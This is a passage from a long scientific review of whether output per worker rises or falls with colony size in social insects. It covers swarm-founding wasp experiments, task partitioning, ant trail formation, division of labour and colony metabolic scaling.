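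The field study can't separate the effect of size from that of age, because larger fire ant colonies are also older. But age differences tend to make output per worker appear to fall as colony size increases, so they are unlikely to have hidden a real decline.

### Making wasps start again

Swarm-founding wasps begin a colony as a group of queens and workers that leave the old nest together. Michener's figures for these wasps came from nests in Guyana, which has no winter, so the nests were at different stages of development and hard to compare. Counting eggs probably made the comparison less reliable, because Bouwma and colleagues note that young, small colonies are likely to have more eggs per female than mature ones.

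Jeanne and the statistician Erik Nordheim avoided both problems with *Polybia occidentalis*, a common wasp of the American tropics. They pulled the nests apart, which makes the adults leave as a swarm, settle nearby and build again. After 25 days they collected each new nest and everything in it. An egg takes slightly longer than that to become an adult, so every adult on the nest belonged to the original swarm, and that swarm had produced all the cells and brood. Founding swarms vary widely in size, so they could compare small and large groups at the same stage.

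Jeanne and Nordheim (1996), in *Productivity in a social wasp*, found that output rose faster than the number of wasps, both in cells built and in dry weight of brood. These are the figures for a typical small colony and a typical large one among the 19 they studied, with totals calculated from the output per female:

| | 278 females | 719 females | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells per female | 3.6 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
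| Brood per female | 10.4 mg | 19.4 mg | 1.9 |
| All cells | about 1,000 | about 4,530 | 4.5 |
| All brood | 2.9 g | 13.9 g | 4.8 |

The larger colony had 2.6 times as many wasps as the smaller one and built 4.5 times as many cells. A power law through these two points would have an exponent of about 1.6 for cells and 1.7 for brood. Neither a fixed contribution from a queen nor a shortage of food could produce an effect this strong. Jeanne and Nordheim attributed it to shorter waits in large groups when one builder hands material to another.

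The largest colony in each of the two years didn't fit this pattern, because it reared unusually little brood. Jeanne and Nordheim gave three possible reasons. Brood production per wasp might peak at an intermediate colony size and then decline. These two colonies also had the lowest proportion of queens, so they may have been short of eggs. Or they may have come from mature colonies, which might put a smaller share of their effort into brood even after a forced move. Two colonies are too few to choose between these explanations. The first would matter most, because it would mean that brood production per wasp stops rising with colony size within the range of swarms found in nature.

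### Karsai and Wenzel's objection

In 1998 Istvan Karsai and John Wenzel, who had earlier proposed the variance argument with Pickering, reinterpreted the *Polybia* data as support for Michener. According to Bouwma and colleagues, they did so because the number of cells per wasp varied more among small swarms than among large ones, as the variance argument predicts.

Bouwma and colleagues replied that greater scatter among small colonies does not imply a higher average. If small colonies build one to seven cells per wasp and large ones build three to five, the most and least productive nests will both be small, yet both groups can average four. Michener's claim was about the average, which was lower in small colonies in Jeanne and Nordheim's sample. The weight of brood per wasp, the better measure of what a colony has invested, did not vary more among small colonies.

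Jeanne and colleagues add that Karsai and Wenzel ignored a significant difference between the two years, included colonies already known to be outliers, and gave no statistical support for their conclusion. In such a small sample, swarms might happen to be small in a good year and large in a bad one. Combining the years would then show output per wasp falling with size, even if size had no effect in either year.

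Both replies come from the group whose data were in dispute, but the point about averages doesn't depend on whose data they are. Karsai and Wenzel had found support for the variance argument, which is compatible with any trend in the average, but they had not found Michener's decline.

Jeanne and Nordheim's conclusion that output per wasp increased with colony size was also fragile. In 2006 Bouwma, Nordheim and Jeanne acknowledged that the increase rested largely on two very large colonies. Without them, colony size had no significant effect. When Jeanne and colleagues analysed the two years separately for their 2022 review, the confidence interval for the exponent included 1 in each year. But each year had only about ten of the 19 colonies, so this result can't rule out a moderate increase.

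### More colonies and a second species

The earlier result depended on two colonies, but Bouwma, Howard and Jeanne (2005), in *Parasitism in a social wasp*, used the same procedure on 66 *Polybia* swarms between 1998 and 2000. They mainly studied gregarines, single-celled parasites that are common in these wasps during the wet season. Infected workers made fewer foraging trips, and heavily infected colonies built fewer cells and reared less brood per wasp. After allowing for infection, the proportion of queens, the date and the year, they found no significant effect of colony size on cells per wasp in the 66 colonies, or on brood weight per wasp in the 53 with usable weights.

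Bouwma and colleagues studied *Parachartergus fraternus*, another swarm-founding wasp, at the same site near Cañas in Costa Rica. They collected 16 colonies in 1996 and 19 in 1997, with between 27 and 735 adults each. The average colony built 2.6 cells and reared 14.6 mg of brood per adult. The researchers could not explain why two colonies built nests but reared no brood, and they left these two out of the analysis of brood weight. Colony size again had no significant effect on either measure. The year and the collection date together accounted for 59% of the variation in brood weight per adult. Colonies did worse in 1996, perhaps because heavy rain kept the foragers in the nest for three separate weeks.

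| Study | Species | Colonies | Cells per wasp in larger colonies | Brood weight per wasp in larger colonies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeanne and Nordheim | *Polybia occidentalis* | 19 | Higher | Higher |
| Bouwma and colleagues, 2005 | *Polybia occidentalis* | 66 (53 for brood) | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Bouwma and colleagues, 2006 | *Parachartergus fraternus* | 35 (33 for brood) | No significant effect | No significant effect |

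A non-significant result may only mean that a study was too small to detect an effect. This can be checked for *Parachartergus* because the paper lists every colony. A straight-line fit to its data on logarithmic axes gives an exponent of about 1.03 for cells, with a 95% range of very roughly 0.85 to 1.2. That range excludes a decline in output per worker like the one in Porter and Tschinkel's fire ants, but not a mild decline with an exponent of 0.95.

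Unlike in Michener's data, larger colonies tended to rear more brood per adult. In 1996 the three colonies with more than 400 adults averaged 13.5 mg of brood per adult, against 4.9 mg for the six brood-rearing colonies with fewer than 150. In 1997 the averages were 23.0 mg for four large colonies and 12.9 mg for three small ones. Part of the 1997 difference comes from timing, since colonies did better early in the season and the two largest were among the first collected. But there is no sign that large colonies were worse at rearing brood. The two largest, with 711 and 735 adults, reared 39.0 and 23.4 mg per adult, well above the average, so the drop that Jeanne and Nordheim saw in their largest *Polybia* colonies did not appear in this species.

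One remaining bias probably favors small colonies, because the researchers divided output by the number of adults still alive on day 25. Small *Polybia* swarms lose a slightly larger share of their members before then, so the count misses a larger share of the wasps that contributed to the nest. If *Parachartergus* swarms do the same, small colonies look a little more productive than they are.

The 66 later *Polybia* colonies should carry more weight than the original 19, and output per wasp is probably about constant across colony sizes, with some chance of a modest increase. There is no good evidence of a decline in either species once all the colonies are at the same stage. This removes most of the support that swarm-founding wasps gave to Michener's rule, but it doesn't show that he was wrong about sweat bees or honey bees.

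The wasps also differed from the laboratory fire ants in their supply of eggs. About 8% of the adults in an average *Parachartergus* colony were queens, or around 20 in a colony of 266, so a larger swarm usually had more egg-layers as well as more workers. The fire ant colonies had one queen each at both sizes. This difference fits the idea that the ants' output per worker fell because there were too few eggs, but ants and wasps differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

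All the wasp results come from groups of fewer than about a thousand wasps in the first 25 days of a nest, before any new workers have emerged. Colonies of at least one other swarm-founding wasp reach millions of adults, and nobody has run this experiment on colonies near that size.

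## How work changes as colonies grow, studied from 1986 to 2018

In the Costa Rican experiments, output per wasp stayed about the same across colony sizes. Perhaps a wasp works the same way whether she has 50 nestmates or 700, or perhaps the gains and losses of being in a larger group roughly cancel out. Biologists can't tell which by counting brood, so some timed and tracked the workers themselves.

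### Handing over wood pulp

In 1986, Jeanne timed *Polybia occidentalis* wasps working on their nests. These wasps build with wood pulp and split the job into stages, which is called task partitioning. Some wasps fetch pulp, others fetch water, and builders at the nest take the loads from them.

Jeanne compared wasp colonies averaging 512 adults with colonies averaging 32. According to Jeanne and colleagues, the large colonies needed 57% as much time as the small ones to do a standard amount of building. This is presumably the combined working time of all the wasps on the job. If so, an hour of work in a large colony achieved as much as an hour and three quarters in a small one.

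Most of the saving came from shorter waits. Tasks in which one wasp passes material to another at the nest took 45% less time in large colonies than in small ones, while fetching pulp and water, which involves no hand-over, took only 11% less. Individual wasps were therefore only slightly quicker at their own jobs. If these two kinds of task made up the whole job, tasks with hand-overs must have taken more than nine tenths of the working time in small colonies for the total to fall by 43%.

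Very small colonies can do badly under this system. In a colony of 14 females that Jeanne watched, foragers kept bringing home full loads, which were much more than the builders could work with, and then waited an extremely long time to pass them on. Each wasp would probably have done better to fetch her own pulp and build with it, as paper wasps do, but *Polybia* apparently can't change its method. Two species of yellowjacket can change theirs as the colony grows. Foragers in small, young colonies usually distribute prey and nectar themselves, and they start handing it to nestmates once the colony is larger.

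### Why the wait shrinks

Anderson and Ratnieks (1999), in *Task partitioning in insect societies*, simulated such hand-overs and found that the waiting time falls roughly exponentially as colony size increases. Workers wait because, by chance, foragers with loads and nestmates free to take them rarely turn up in equal numbers, and this mismatch is relatively larger in a small colony.

A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a colony has as many builders as foragers. At any moment, each forager has a 50% chance of being at the nest with a load, and each builder has a 50% chance of being free to take one. Loaded foragers pair off with free builders, and any left over wait.

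| Foragers (and as many builders) | Wasps ready for a hand-over, on average | Wasps without a partner, on average | Share waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.1 | 27% |
| 16 | 16 | 2.2 | 14% |
| 100 | 100 | 5.6 | 5.6% |

With 100 foragers and 100 builders, 52 foragers and 47 builders might be ready at a typical moment, which leaves five foragers waiting. The number waiting grows only as the square root of the group's size, so the share waiting shrinks. This decline is less steep than in Anderson and Ratnieks's simulation because the calculation covers single moments and leaves out how queues build up.

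This gain shrinks quickly as colonies grow. Going from one forager to four raises the share of wasps with a partner from 50% to 73%, but no increase beyond 100 foragers can raise output per wasp by more than about 6%. That may be why shorter waits were clear in Jeanne's comparison, where the small colonies had about 32 wasps, but hard to see in later counts from larger swarms. It also casts some doubt on Jeanne and Nordheim's explanation of their 1996 result. For shorter waits alone to multiply the number of cells per wasp by 1.8, builders and foragers in the colony of 278 would have had to spend at least 44% of their time waiting.

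The calculation also assumes the colony keeps its foragers and builders in balance. If it has a fifth fewer builders than foragers, at least 11% of the wasps ready for a hand-over will lack a partner, however large the colony is.

Larger groups also cope better with failures. Suppose two foragers and two builders each have an 80% chance of completing their part. If each forager supplies only one particular builder, the chance that at least one load ends up in the nest is 87%. If either forager can supply either builder, it rises to 92%.

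### Trails that need several hundred ants

Waiting times shrink gradually, but some gains appear only above a certain size. Pharaoh's ants (*Monomorium pharaonis*) guide one another to food with a trail of pheromone, a scent that evaporates unless more ants renew it. Beekman, Sumpter and Ratnieks (2001) tested how large a colony must be to keep a trail going. They placed a feeder of sugar solution 50 cm from the nest box and counted the ants at it at fixed intervals (Myers, *Phase Transitions in Insect Populations*, 2006). The number at the feeder did not increase in colonies of fewer than 600 ants but did in larger ones, though not in every trial.

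The researchers also wrote down an equation for x, the number of ants at the feeder, in a colony of n ants:

dx/dt = (α + βx)(n − x) − s·x / (s + x)

The first term is the rate at which ants arrive at the food. Each of the n − x ants elsewhere finds it by chance at rate α, or by following the trail at rate βx, which rises with the number of ants laying scent. The second term is the rate at which ants lose the trail. Each ant on the trail loses it at rate s / (s + x), which is close to 1 when the trail is faint and falls as more ants strengthen it.

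As an invented example, suppose that chance discoveries are negligible, β is 0.001 and s is 50. In a colony of 300, losses exceed arrivals at every value of x, so every trail dies out. In a colony of 700, a trail dies out if it has fewer than 24 ants and grows if it has more. In a colony of more than 1,000, even the faintest trail grows. A colony of intermediate size can therefore forage with or without a trail, depending on how many ants found the food at the start.

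Beekman and her co-workers tested this prediction by giving some colonies a head start. They left the feeder beside the nest until 20 to 40 ants were feeding and then moved it back to 50 cm. Colonies of 300 ants still failed to keep a trail. In colonies of 700, the number at the feeder rose by an average of 4.6 ants with the head start and 2.6 without it. These averages fit the model, but the spread was 3.3 ants in both cases, so the results of many individual trials must have overlapped.

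The figure of 600 ants applies to one species with a feeder half a metre away. A trail would need more ants if the food were farther away or the scent evaporated faster. The experiment measured visits to a feeder, and a trail that brings a few more ants to sugar may do little to help the colony raise more brood.

Other ants show a similar pattern. Beckers and Goss report in *Colony size, communication and ant foraging strategy* that in species with smaller colonies, a successful forager recruits one or a few nestmates directly, while the species with the largest colonies rely on permanent chemical communication. Other differences between the species could also contribute to this pattern.

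### Gains in the smallest groups

Some gains need only two insects. Jeanne and colleagues cite evidence that foraging can more than double when a second female joins. A lone bee may stay at home for much of the day to guard her nest, but in a pair, one can guard while the other forages all day. In an invented example where a lone bee forages for 40% of the day, the pair collects 2.5 times as much as she does. If larger groups still need only one guard, the share of the group's time spent foraging rises from 50% with two bees to 67% with three and 90% with ten.

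*Fitness benefits and emergent division of labour* (2018) reports an experiment, led by the biologist Yuko Ulrich, on slightly larger groups of clonal raider ants (*Ooceraea biroi*). Ulrich, Kronauer and Tokita explain in *Emergent division of labor among clonal ants* (2019) that this species has no queens. Its workers are genetically identical, and any of them can nurse, forage and lay eggs. The team set up colonies of one to 16 ants of the same age, marked each ant with dots of paint, and tracked them all with webcams and software.

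Even in groups of six, different ants regularly did different tasks. Larger groups were more specialised, kept conditions in the colony steadier and produced more offspring per ant.

The usual explanation for such specialisation is that ants differ slightly in how readily they respond to a need, such as hungry larvae. The most responsive ant feeds the larvae first, which keeps their hunger below the level at which the others would start. *The emergence of division of labor among clonal ants* reports that a model in which ants did not directly influence one another reproduced the data, although the team had at first expected such influence to be necessary as well.

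The model also suggested that the steadier conditions came mainly from the number of ants, and less from specialisation. For example, if each ant independently spends 30% of her time with the larvae, a lone ant leaves them unattended 70% of the time. With six ants, this falls to 12%, and with 16 to 0.3%, even if no ant specialises. Adding a seventeenth ant can hardly reduce that further, so Ulrich's result is good evidence that output per head rises in very small groups, but little evidence about colonies of thousands.

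### Specialists and idle workers

Anna Dornhaus and colleagues found that workers of the ant *Temnothorax albipennis* did not specialise more in larger colonies, and that specialists did not work faster. Biologists have often cited both effects as a further advantage of large colonies.

Dornhaus (2008), in *Specialization Does Not Predict Individual Efficiency in an Ant*, measured how much work individual ants did per unit of time in four tasks: collecting honey, collecting protein, gathering nest material and carrying brood to a new nest. Specialists were no more efficient than generalists. Dornhaus, Holley and Franks (2009), in *Larger colonies do not have more specialized workers*, then compared colonies of different sizes. Workers in larger colonies were no more specialised, and division of labour across the whole colony was no stronger.

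The 2009 study found that small colonies depended more on a few very active ants. For several tasks, the busiest worker did a significantly larger share of the work in a small colony than in a large one. *Why do not all workers work*, by Dornhaus, Holley and colleagues, found the same when colonies moved to a new nest. In one colony, a single ant carried 57% of all the items, and that colony would slow down badly if it lost that ant. A larger colony spreads the work more evenly and is probably safer, even if it is no faster per head.

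*Temnothorax* may be unusual in some of these respects. *Division of labor increases with colony size in the harvester ant* reports that workers specialise more in larger colonies, regardless of the colony's age. Specialists also outperform generalists in several bumble bee species. A bumble bee that keeps to one kind of flower makes fewer mistakes and handles each flower faster. Among ants, however, *Targeted worker removal reveals a lack of flexibility in brood transport specialisation* notes that the clear examples of specialists outperforming generalists all come from species whose workers differ greatly in body size, such as those with large-bodied fighters. More specialisation in a larger colony is therefore weak evidence of more output per worker unless someone has also measured how fast the specialists work.

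Fewell and Harrison conclude that the proportion of workers at rest does not generally depend on colony size, although idleness is a common explanation for output per worker falling as colonies grow. More than half the workers in a colony are often inactive at any one time, and output per worker would fall if that share rose with colony size. In their 2009 *Temnothorax* study, Dornhaus and colleagues found no higher proportion of inactive workers in larger colonies, though Jeanne and colleagues cite the study among those that point to growing numbers of them. Fewell and Harrison add that larger colonies often assign a larger share of workers to maintenance and reserve than to foraging and brood care.

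Whether extra workers are idle should depend on how much work there is. *Costs of task allocation with local feedback* points out that hardly anyone has measured how the amount of available work changes with the number of workers. In the larger laboratory colonies of fire ants, a shortage of eggs may have left some nurses with nothing to do.

### What runs short

Jeanne and colleagues list nine reasons biologists have given for a decline in output per worker. Most describe something that doesn't grow as fast as the colony. The table combines two overlapping reasons about reserve workers, and its last column is an inference from how each cause works.

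| What runs short | How it lowers output per worker | Where it should matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs | The queen's laying lags behind the number of workers | Colonies with one queen |
| Useful work | More workers stay idle or in reserve | Colonies short of brood or food |
| Good nurses | Large-bodied workers rear larvae poorly | Ants with workers of very different sizes |
| Room around the brood | Nurses can't all reach the larvae | Ants that heap their brood together |
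| Short routes in the nest | Food and signals travel farther | Large, spread-out nests |
| Food nearby | Foragers have to search a larger area | Large colonies in poor habitat |
| Nest space | Insects crowd one another | Nests in hollow twigs and other fixed cavities |
| Chances to reproduce | Females spend time fighting over rank | Small colonies in which any female can breed |

These causes would produce different curves. For example, if each worker needs the food from a fixed area of land, the total area grows in proportion to the number of workers, N, and the average distance to food grows as √N. Foragers in a colony of 10,000 then travel ten times as far as those in a colony of 100. If a trip in the small colony takes 12 minutes, 2 of them travel and 10 searching and loading, a trip in the large colony takes 30 minutes, 20 of them travel, and each forager brings home only 40% as much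 food per hour. Some species can offset part of this loss because their specialist foragers travel farther and carry larger loads. The loss doesn't occur in a laboratory colony with food beside the nest.

Nurses could become more crowded around the brood as a colony grows. If ants pile their brood into a ball, its volume grows in proportion to the number of larvae, but its surface grows only as the two-thirds power of that number. A pile with ten times as many larvae therefore has room for only 4.6 times as many nurses. However, ants can avoid this by making several piles, and the evidence for crowding is disputed.

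Crowding is a more plausible explanation for bees that nest in hollow twigs, because the walls can't move. Jeanne and colleagues describe it as one explanation for why output per female peaks at a small group size in several of these species. In this account, small groups gain from shared defence, better-organised work and less nest-building work per female, until overcrowding outweighs these gains.

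Fights over reproduction could explain why some small societies do worse than others. Sweat bees that start a nest together form a dominance hierarchy, while many twig-nesting bees are less aggressive. Across 86 data sets, Jeanne and colleagues found that output per female declined more often in sweat bees and a related family than in the group that includes the twig-nesters (p = 0.02). Nobody has shown that fighting causes the difference. If it does, the problem should be smaller in honey bees and most ants with large colonies, because their workers have little chance of becoming queens.

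Paper wasps also fight over rank, and are one of the clearest examples of falling returns. For *Predictors of nest growth*, Lena Grinsted and Jeremy Field studied 65 nests of *Polistes dominula* in southern Spain, each with 2 to 12 females and no adult workers yet. They counted the cells in each nest twice, usually about a month apart, and fitted a curve to the number of cells added per day.

By that curve, adding a third wasp to a pair increases the rate of building by 23%, or 0.11 cells a day, but it would take a 50% increase to keep output per wasp constant. An eleventh wasp adds 0.7%, and a twelfth reduces the total by 1%. The curve implies that output per wasp falls from about 0.24 cells a day in a pair to 0.11 in a group of ten, which corresponds to a scaling exponent of about 0.5. This decline is much steeper than any in the swarm-founding wasps.

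The evidence is stronger for a steep decline in output per head than for a peak in total output. The squared term that bends the curve was only marginally significant (p = 0.098), and only eight nests had more than eight females. The researchers also measured output in cells rather than brood, although in 17 nests they followed for longer, those built faster had more and older brood when the first workers emerged.

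Body size, variation in body size and relatedness had no detectable effect on growth, so there was no sign that wasps of different sizes divided the work among themselves. Grinsted and Field argue that falling returns help explain why groups in this population usually have fewer than ten females. A wasp who would add almost nothing to a large nest can join a smaller one or start her own. But *The evolution of eusociality* describes linear increases, so not all small societies follow this pattern.

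### Gains that begin at different sizes

The range of sizes at which new ways of working appear is very wide.

| Approximate colony size | Change in how the insects work |
|---|---|
| 2 | One bee guards while another forages |
| 6 | Clonal raider ants begin to divide labour |
| 100 or fewer | Handing loads to nestmates may become worthwhile |
| 600–700 | Pharaoh's ants can maintain a trail to a feeder 50 cm away |
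| 1,000 | *Formica cunicularia* ants that collect honeydew from aphids divide into collectors, guards and scouts |
| 100,000 | *Formica lugubris* adds ants that only transport honeydew |
| Hundreds of thousands | Dropping leaves from trees may become worthwhile for leafcutter ants |

The last entry, an untested suggestion by Jeanne and colleagues, illustrates how a method can become worthwhile only in a large colony. In many populations of *Atta* leafcutters, each forager climbs a tree, cuts a piece of leaf and carries it home. In others, a few small workers stay in the tree and let pieces fall, and ants on the ground cut them up and collect them. This saves climbing but wastes any pieces the ants don't find.

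Let c be the cost of cutting and dropping a piece, k the cost of climbing up and down, and r the share of fallen pieces that the ants recover. Each recovered piece costs c/r if the ants drop it and c + k if a forager climbs for it. Dropping is cheaper when

r / (1 − r) > c / k

In one population, the ants recovered about half the pieces they dropped, so dropping saved effort if cutting a piece took less effort than a climb. A small colony has fewer ants searching the ground and probably recovers a smaller share. If it recovered only one piece in ten, dropping would save effort only if cutting a piece took less than a ninth of the effort of a climb.

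These gains start at different colony sizes, and each loss depends on what runs short, so we have no reason to expect one curve for all social insects. Output per worker could fall as food gets farther away, rise when the colony becomes large enough to maintain a trail, and fall again when the queen can't lay any faster. A single exponent would average over these changes and apply only to the sizes in the sample. For example, someone who measured Pharaoh's ants only in colonies of 100 to 500 could not have predicted the trails that appear above 600.

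Few studies have connected any of these mechanisms to a colony's total output. Jeanne's measurements of building time come closest, but nobody knows how much the time saved adds to the number of brood the colony rears.

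## Colony metabolism compared across species, 2010 to 2012

In 2010 four researchers treated each colony as if it were a single animal and asked whether its energy use, growth and lifespan depend on its weight as they do in individual animals.

### Kleiber's rule

In the early 1930s the Swiss biologist Max Kleiber compared how much energy resting animals of different sizes use per unit of time, which is their metabolic rate. He concluded that it rises roughly as the three-quarters power of body mass, M:

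metabolic rate = constant × M^0.75

A cat that weighs 100 times as much as a mouse uses only about 32 times as much energy, so a gram of cat uses about a third as much as a gram of mouse.

Kleiber's work also suggested that how efficiently an animal uses energy overall does not depend on its size. Suppose 300 rabbits together weigh as much as one steer. By Kleiber's rule, the rabbits use about 4.2 times as much energy a day as the steer. If growth follows the same power law, they also gain weight 4.2 times as fast. A tonne of hay then produces the same weight gain in the rabbits as in the steer, but the rabbits finish it in about a quarter of the time.

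The exponent of 0.75 is better seen as a rough average than as a law of nature. Many biologists came to regard it as a law, and some explained it by the branching networks, such as blood vessels, that supply an animal's tissues. Glazier (2022), in *Variable metabolic scaling breaks the law*, counted 358 studies from 1900 to 2019 that found significant variation in the exponent, and only 22 that supported a universal value of 0.75. Most exponents lie between 0.5 and 1. For insects, the mean of 54 comparisons within species is 0.83.

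### Five predictions about colonies

Hou, Kaspari, Vander Zanden and Gillooly (2010), in *Energetic basis of colonial living in social insects*, defined a colony's mass, M, as the total mass of its members. They applied five predictions from the theory for single animals to colonies. A colony's energy use should rise more slowly than its mass, roughly as M^0.75. Its production of new tissue should rise at the same rate, because production takes energy. The amount of reproductive tissue should depend on size as it does in animals, and a growing colony should follow the same S-shaped curve as a growing animal. Lifespan should rise roughly as M^0.25, because the theory holds that a body lasts longer if it uses energy more slowly per gram.

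| Feature of the colony | Exponent found | In a colony ten times heavier |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use | 0.81 | 6.5 times as much |
| Production of biomass | 0.83 | 6.8 times as much |
| Reproductive tissue | 0.65 | 4.5 times as much |
| Lifespan | 0.24 | 1.7 times as long |

The exponents look much like those of animals, but the samples behind them are small. The exponent for energy use comes from 12 colonies and has a 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08, so a colony ten times heavier could use anywhere from 3.5 to 12 times as much energy. The interval includes Kleiber's 0.75, but it also includes 1, which would mean that energy use rises in proportion to mass. These data alone therefore don't establish that large colonies use less energy per gram.

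The production exponent is better supported, as it comes from 16 colonies and its interval of 0.68 to 0.98 just excludes 1. However, Hou and colleagues estimated production from the rate of egg-laying. If large and small colonies lose different shares of their eggs and larvae, the exponent for adults reared would be different. An exponent based on eggs also depends heavily on the queen, whose laying may not keep up with the number of workers, as probably happened in the laboratory fire ants.

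Mason, Kwapich and Tschinkel (2015), in *Respiration, worker body size, tempo and activity in whole colonies of ants*, raised another objection. They listed Hou and colleagues' study among several that used substitutes instead of measuring whole colonies directly, such as small groups of ants without brood, the weights of museum specimens and colony sizes from the literature.

The theory also derives production, growth and lifespan largely from energy use, so the five results aren't independent tests of it, even though their data sets differ. If colonies' energy use had an exponent near 0.8 for some reason unrelated to animals, the other predictions could still be about right.

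### Why growth stops

The growth prediction comes from a simple budget. If n is the size of the colony, then

dn/dt = a·n^(3/4) − k·n

The first term is income, expressed as the number of workers that the colony's resources could support or replace, and a sets its level. The second term is upkeep, with each worker costing k. Upkeep grows in proportion to the colony, while income grows more slowly, so upkeep eventually catches up. Growth stops when the two are equal:

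a·n^(3/4) = k·n, so n^(1/4) = a/k, and n* = (a/k)^4

Here n* is the final size. In the following invented example, a is 1 and k is 0.1 per week.

| Workers | Income per week | Upkeep per week | Growth per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 178 | 100 | 78 |
| 3,000 | 405 | 300 | 105 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 1,682 | 2,000 | −318 |

Doubling a raises the final colony size sixteenfold, from 10,000 workers to 160,000, because final size is proportional to the fourth power of a/k. Halving k, the upkeep per worker, has the same effect. Modest differences in food supply could therefore produce very large differences in colony size.

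In this model, income keeps rising with colony size. A colony of 20,000 takes in more than one of 10,000, but not enough more to feed the extra workers. The surplus is largest at (3/4)^4, or 32%, of the final size, which is about 3,160 workers in the example. Beyond that point, each additional worker brings in less than she consumes. If a colony could put its whole surplus into males and gynes, it would produce the most of them by staying at about a third of its final size.

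The sixteenfold figure depends on the exponent being exactly 3/4. For a general exponent b, the final size is (a/k)^(1/(1−b)). With the 0.81 that Hou and colleagues found, doubling a multiplies the final size by about 38, and with 0.55, the bottom of their interval, by less than five. The interval also includes b = 1, for which there is no final size, and a colony whose income exceeds its upkeep keeps growing until something else stops it.

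Hou and colleagues reported that recorded growth curves fitted the theory. This is weak support for the mechanism, because many processes produce an S-shaped curve. The logistic equation, the usual model of a population that fills its habitat, also produces one, but its growth is fastest at half the final size instead of the third that the theory predicts. Telling the two apart would take frequent counts midway through a colony's growth. Worker numbers also level off when a colony switches to rearing males and gynes, even if it still has plenty of food.

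### Less per worker, the same per unit of energy

The exponents for production and energy use are almost equal. This suggests a way to reconcile Michener's decline with the energy savings of large colonies. Taking 0.83 and 0.81 at face value, a larger colony compares with a smaller one as follows:

| Colony heavier by | Production per gram of colony | Energy use per gram of colony | Production per unit of energy |
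|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 68% | 65% | 105% |
| 100 times | 46% | 42% | 110% |

If workers weigh the same in both colonies, production per gram is also production per worker. The colony 100 times heavier then produces less than half as much brood per worker, which is Michener's pattern. But each of its workers also uses less than half as much energy, so brood per unit of energy does not fall. The steer likewise grows more slowly per kilogram than the rabbits without wasting hay. A colony that resembles a single animal should therefore show falling output per worker without being wasteful.

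Longer life may also offset the slower production. If production per gram varies as M^(−0.17) and lifespan as M^0.24, lifetime production per gram varies as M^0.07, so a gram of a large colony produces slightly more over the colony's life than a gram of a small one. Selection depends on lifetime output, so even an accurate brood count from a single day could mislead.

Even so, efficient use of food gives a paper wasp no reason to join a nest if she could rear more young alone. Michener's paradox therefore remains for any species whose females can choose where to work.

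The evidence for equal exponents is also weak. The two estimates differ by 0.02, and if they are independent, the 95% range for the difference is roughly −0.26 to 0.30. At the ends of that range, a colony ten times heavier would produce about half as much per unit of energy as the smaller one, or twice as much. The comparison is mostly between species, whereas Michener's claim was about colonies of the same species. In the Costa Rican wasps, output per female did not fall, so there was no decline to explain.

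Larger colonies may even produce more per unit of energy, as Fewell and Harrison concluded from their review. Fungus-growing ants may be an example. In his dissertation on ant energetics, *The ecological importance of ant colony size*, Jonathan Shik found that larger colonies of these ants obtained more fungus for relatively less metabolic work. Most of the energy went to the fungus, which far outweighs the ants.

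Shik's dissertation also shows that the choice of unit matters in comparisons between species, as it did among Tschinkel's fire ant colonies. Species with larger colonies produced relatively fewer winged males and queens, but each was larger, so their total weight relative to the colony was about the same.

### The argument for selection on whole colonies

In *Eusocial insects as superorganisms* (2010), Hou, Kaspari and Gillooly argued that the match between colonies and animals is evidence that a colony is a kind of organism, and that natural selection acts on whole colonies. A body's cells work together because the body reproduces as a unit. If a colony's energy use, growth and lifespan depend on size in the same way as a body's, selection may have shaped workers to serve the colony much as it shaped cells to serve the body. A later study, *Reverse social contagion as a mechanism for regulating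 mass behaviors* (2024), also supports the view that ants control their energy use at the colony level.

The exponents add little to the case that selection acts on some whole colonies. There are good independent reasons to think it does, as in honey bees, whose workers can't found colonies of their own. A pile of identical ants that ignored one another would have an exponent of 1 for energy use, and the interval found by Hou and colleagues includes 1. Exponents for animals range so widely that almost any value between 0.5 and 1 could have counted as a match. Biologists still disagree about why animals follow Kleiber's rule, so a colony could follow it for any of several reasons.

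### The same scaling from the size of the workers

Two years later, Shik, Hou, Kay and colleagues (2012) offered a simpler explanation in *Towards a general life-history model of the superorganism*. Their model predicts a colony's energy use, growth and survival from the body sizes and metabolic rates of its individual ants.

The central step takes only a little algebra. Suppose that a colony has N workers that each weigh w, and that each worker follows Kleiber's rule, using c·w^0.75. The colony weighs M = N·w, so its total energy use is

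N·c·w^0.75 = c·M·w^(−0.25)

If workers weigh the same in heavy colonies as in light ones, total energy use is proportional to M and the exponent is 1. If species with heavier colonies tend to have heavier workers, with w growing as M^x, the exponent is 1 − x/4.

| How worker weight changes in a colony ten times heavier | x | Exponent for the colony's energy use |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 1 |
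| 2.5 times as heavy | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| 5.8 times as heavy | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 10 times as heavy, with no more workers | 1 | 0.75 |

This calculation treats every ant as if she lived alone. It can give the exponent that Hou and colleagues found without assuming division of labour, savings from cooperation or selection on colonies. The same can happen within a species if larger colonies have a greater share of large workers. In his dissertation, Shik measured *Pheidole* ants, which have small workers and large ones called majors, and found that the majors may save their colonies energy even at rest.

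Some explanations for the exponent in animals can't easily apply to colonies. Harrison, Biewener, Bernhardt and colleagues (2022), in *An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals*, point out that researchers usually measure colonies with unlimited food and ample oxygen. Limits on delivering food or oxygen are therefore unlikely to explain why large colonies use less energy per gram, and so are problems with losing heat.

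Colonies also differ from single animals in geometry. A large animal has less surface per gram than a small one, which could limit how fast it exchanges heat and materials with its surroundings. A colony grows by adding separate insects, so its total surface grows in proportion to its mass. Pequeno and Glazier (2025), in *Divergent evolution of colony‐level metabolic scaling in ants*, conclude that a colony's geometry is unlikely to explain an exponent below 1. They suggest looking at the colony's composition and how active its members are. For example, a larger share of inactive workers or big workers would lower energy use per gram.

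### Whole colonies of fifteen species

Mason and colleagues tested the scaling directly. They collected ants of 15 species in a Florida forest and kept them in the laboratory at about 30 °C, aiming for four parts workers to one part brood by weight. They then put each colony in a clear, airtight chamber and filmed the ants while measuring the carbon dioxide the colony gave off.

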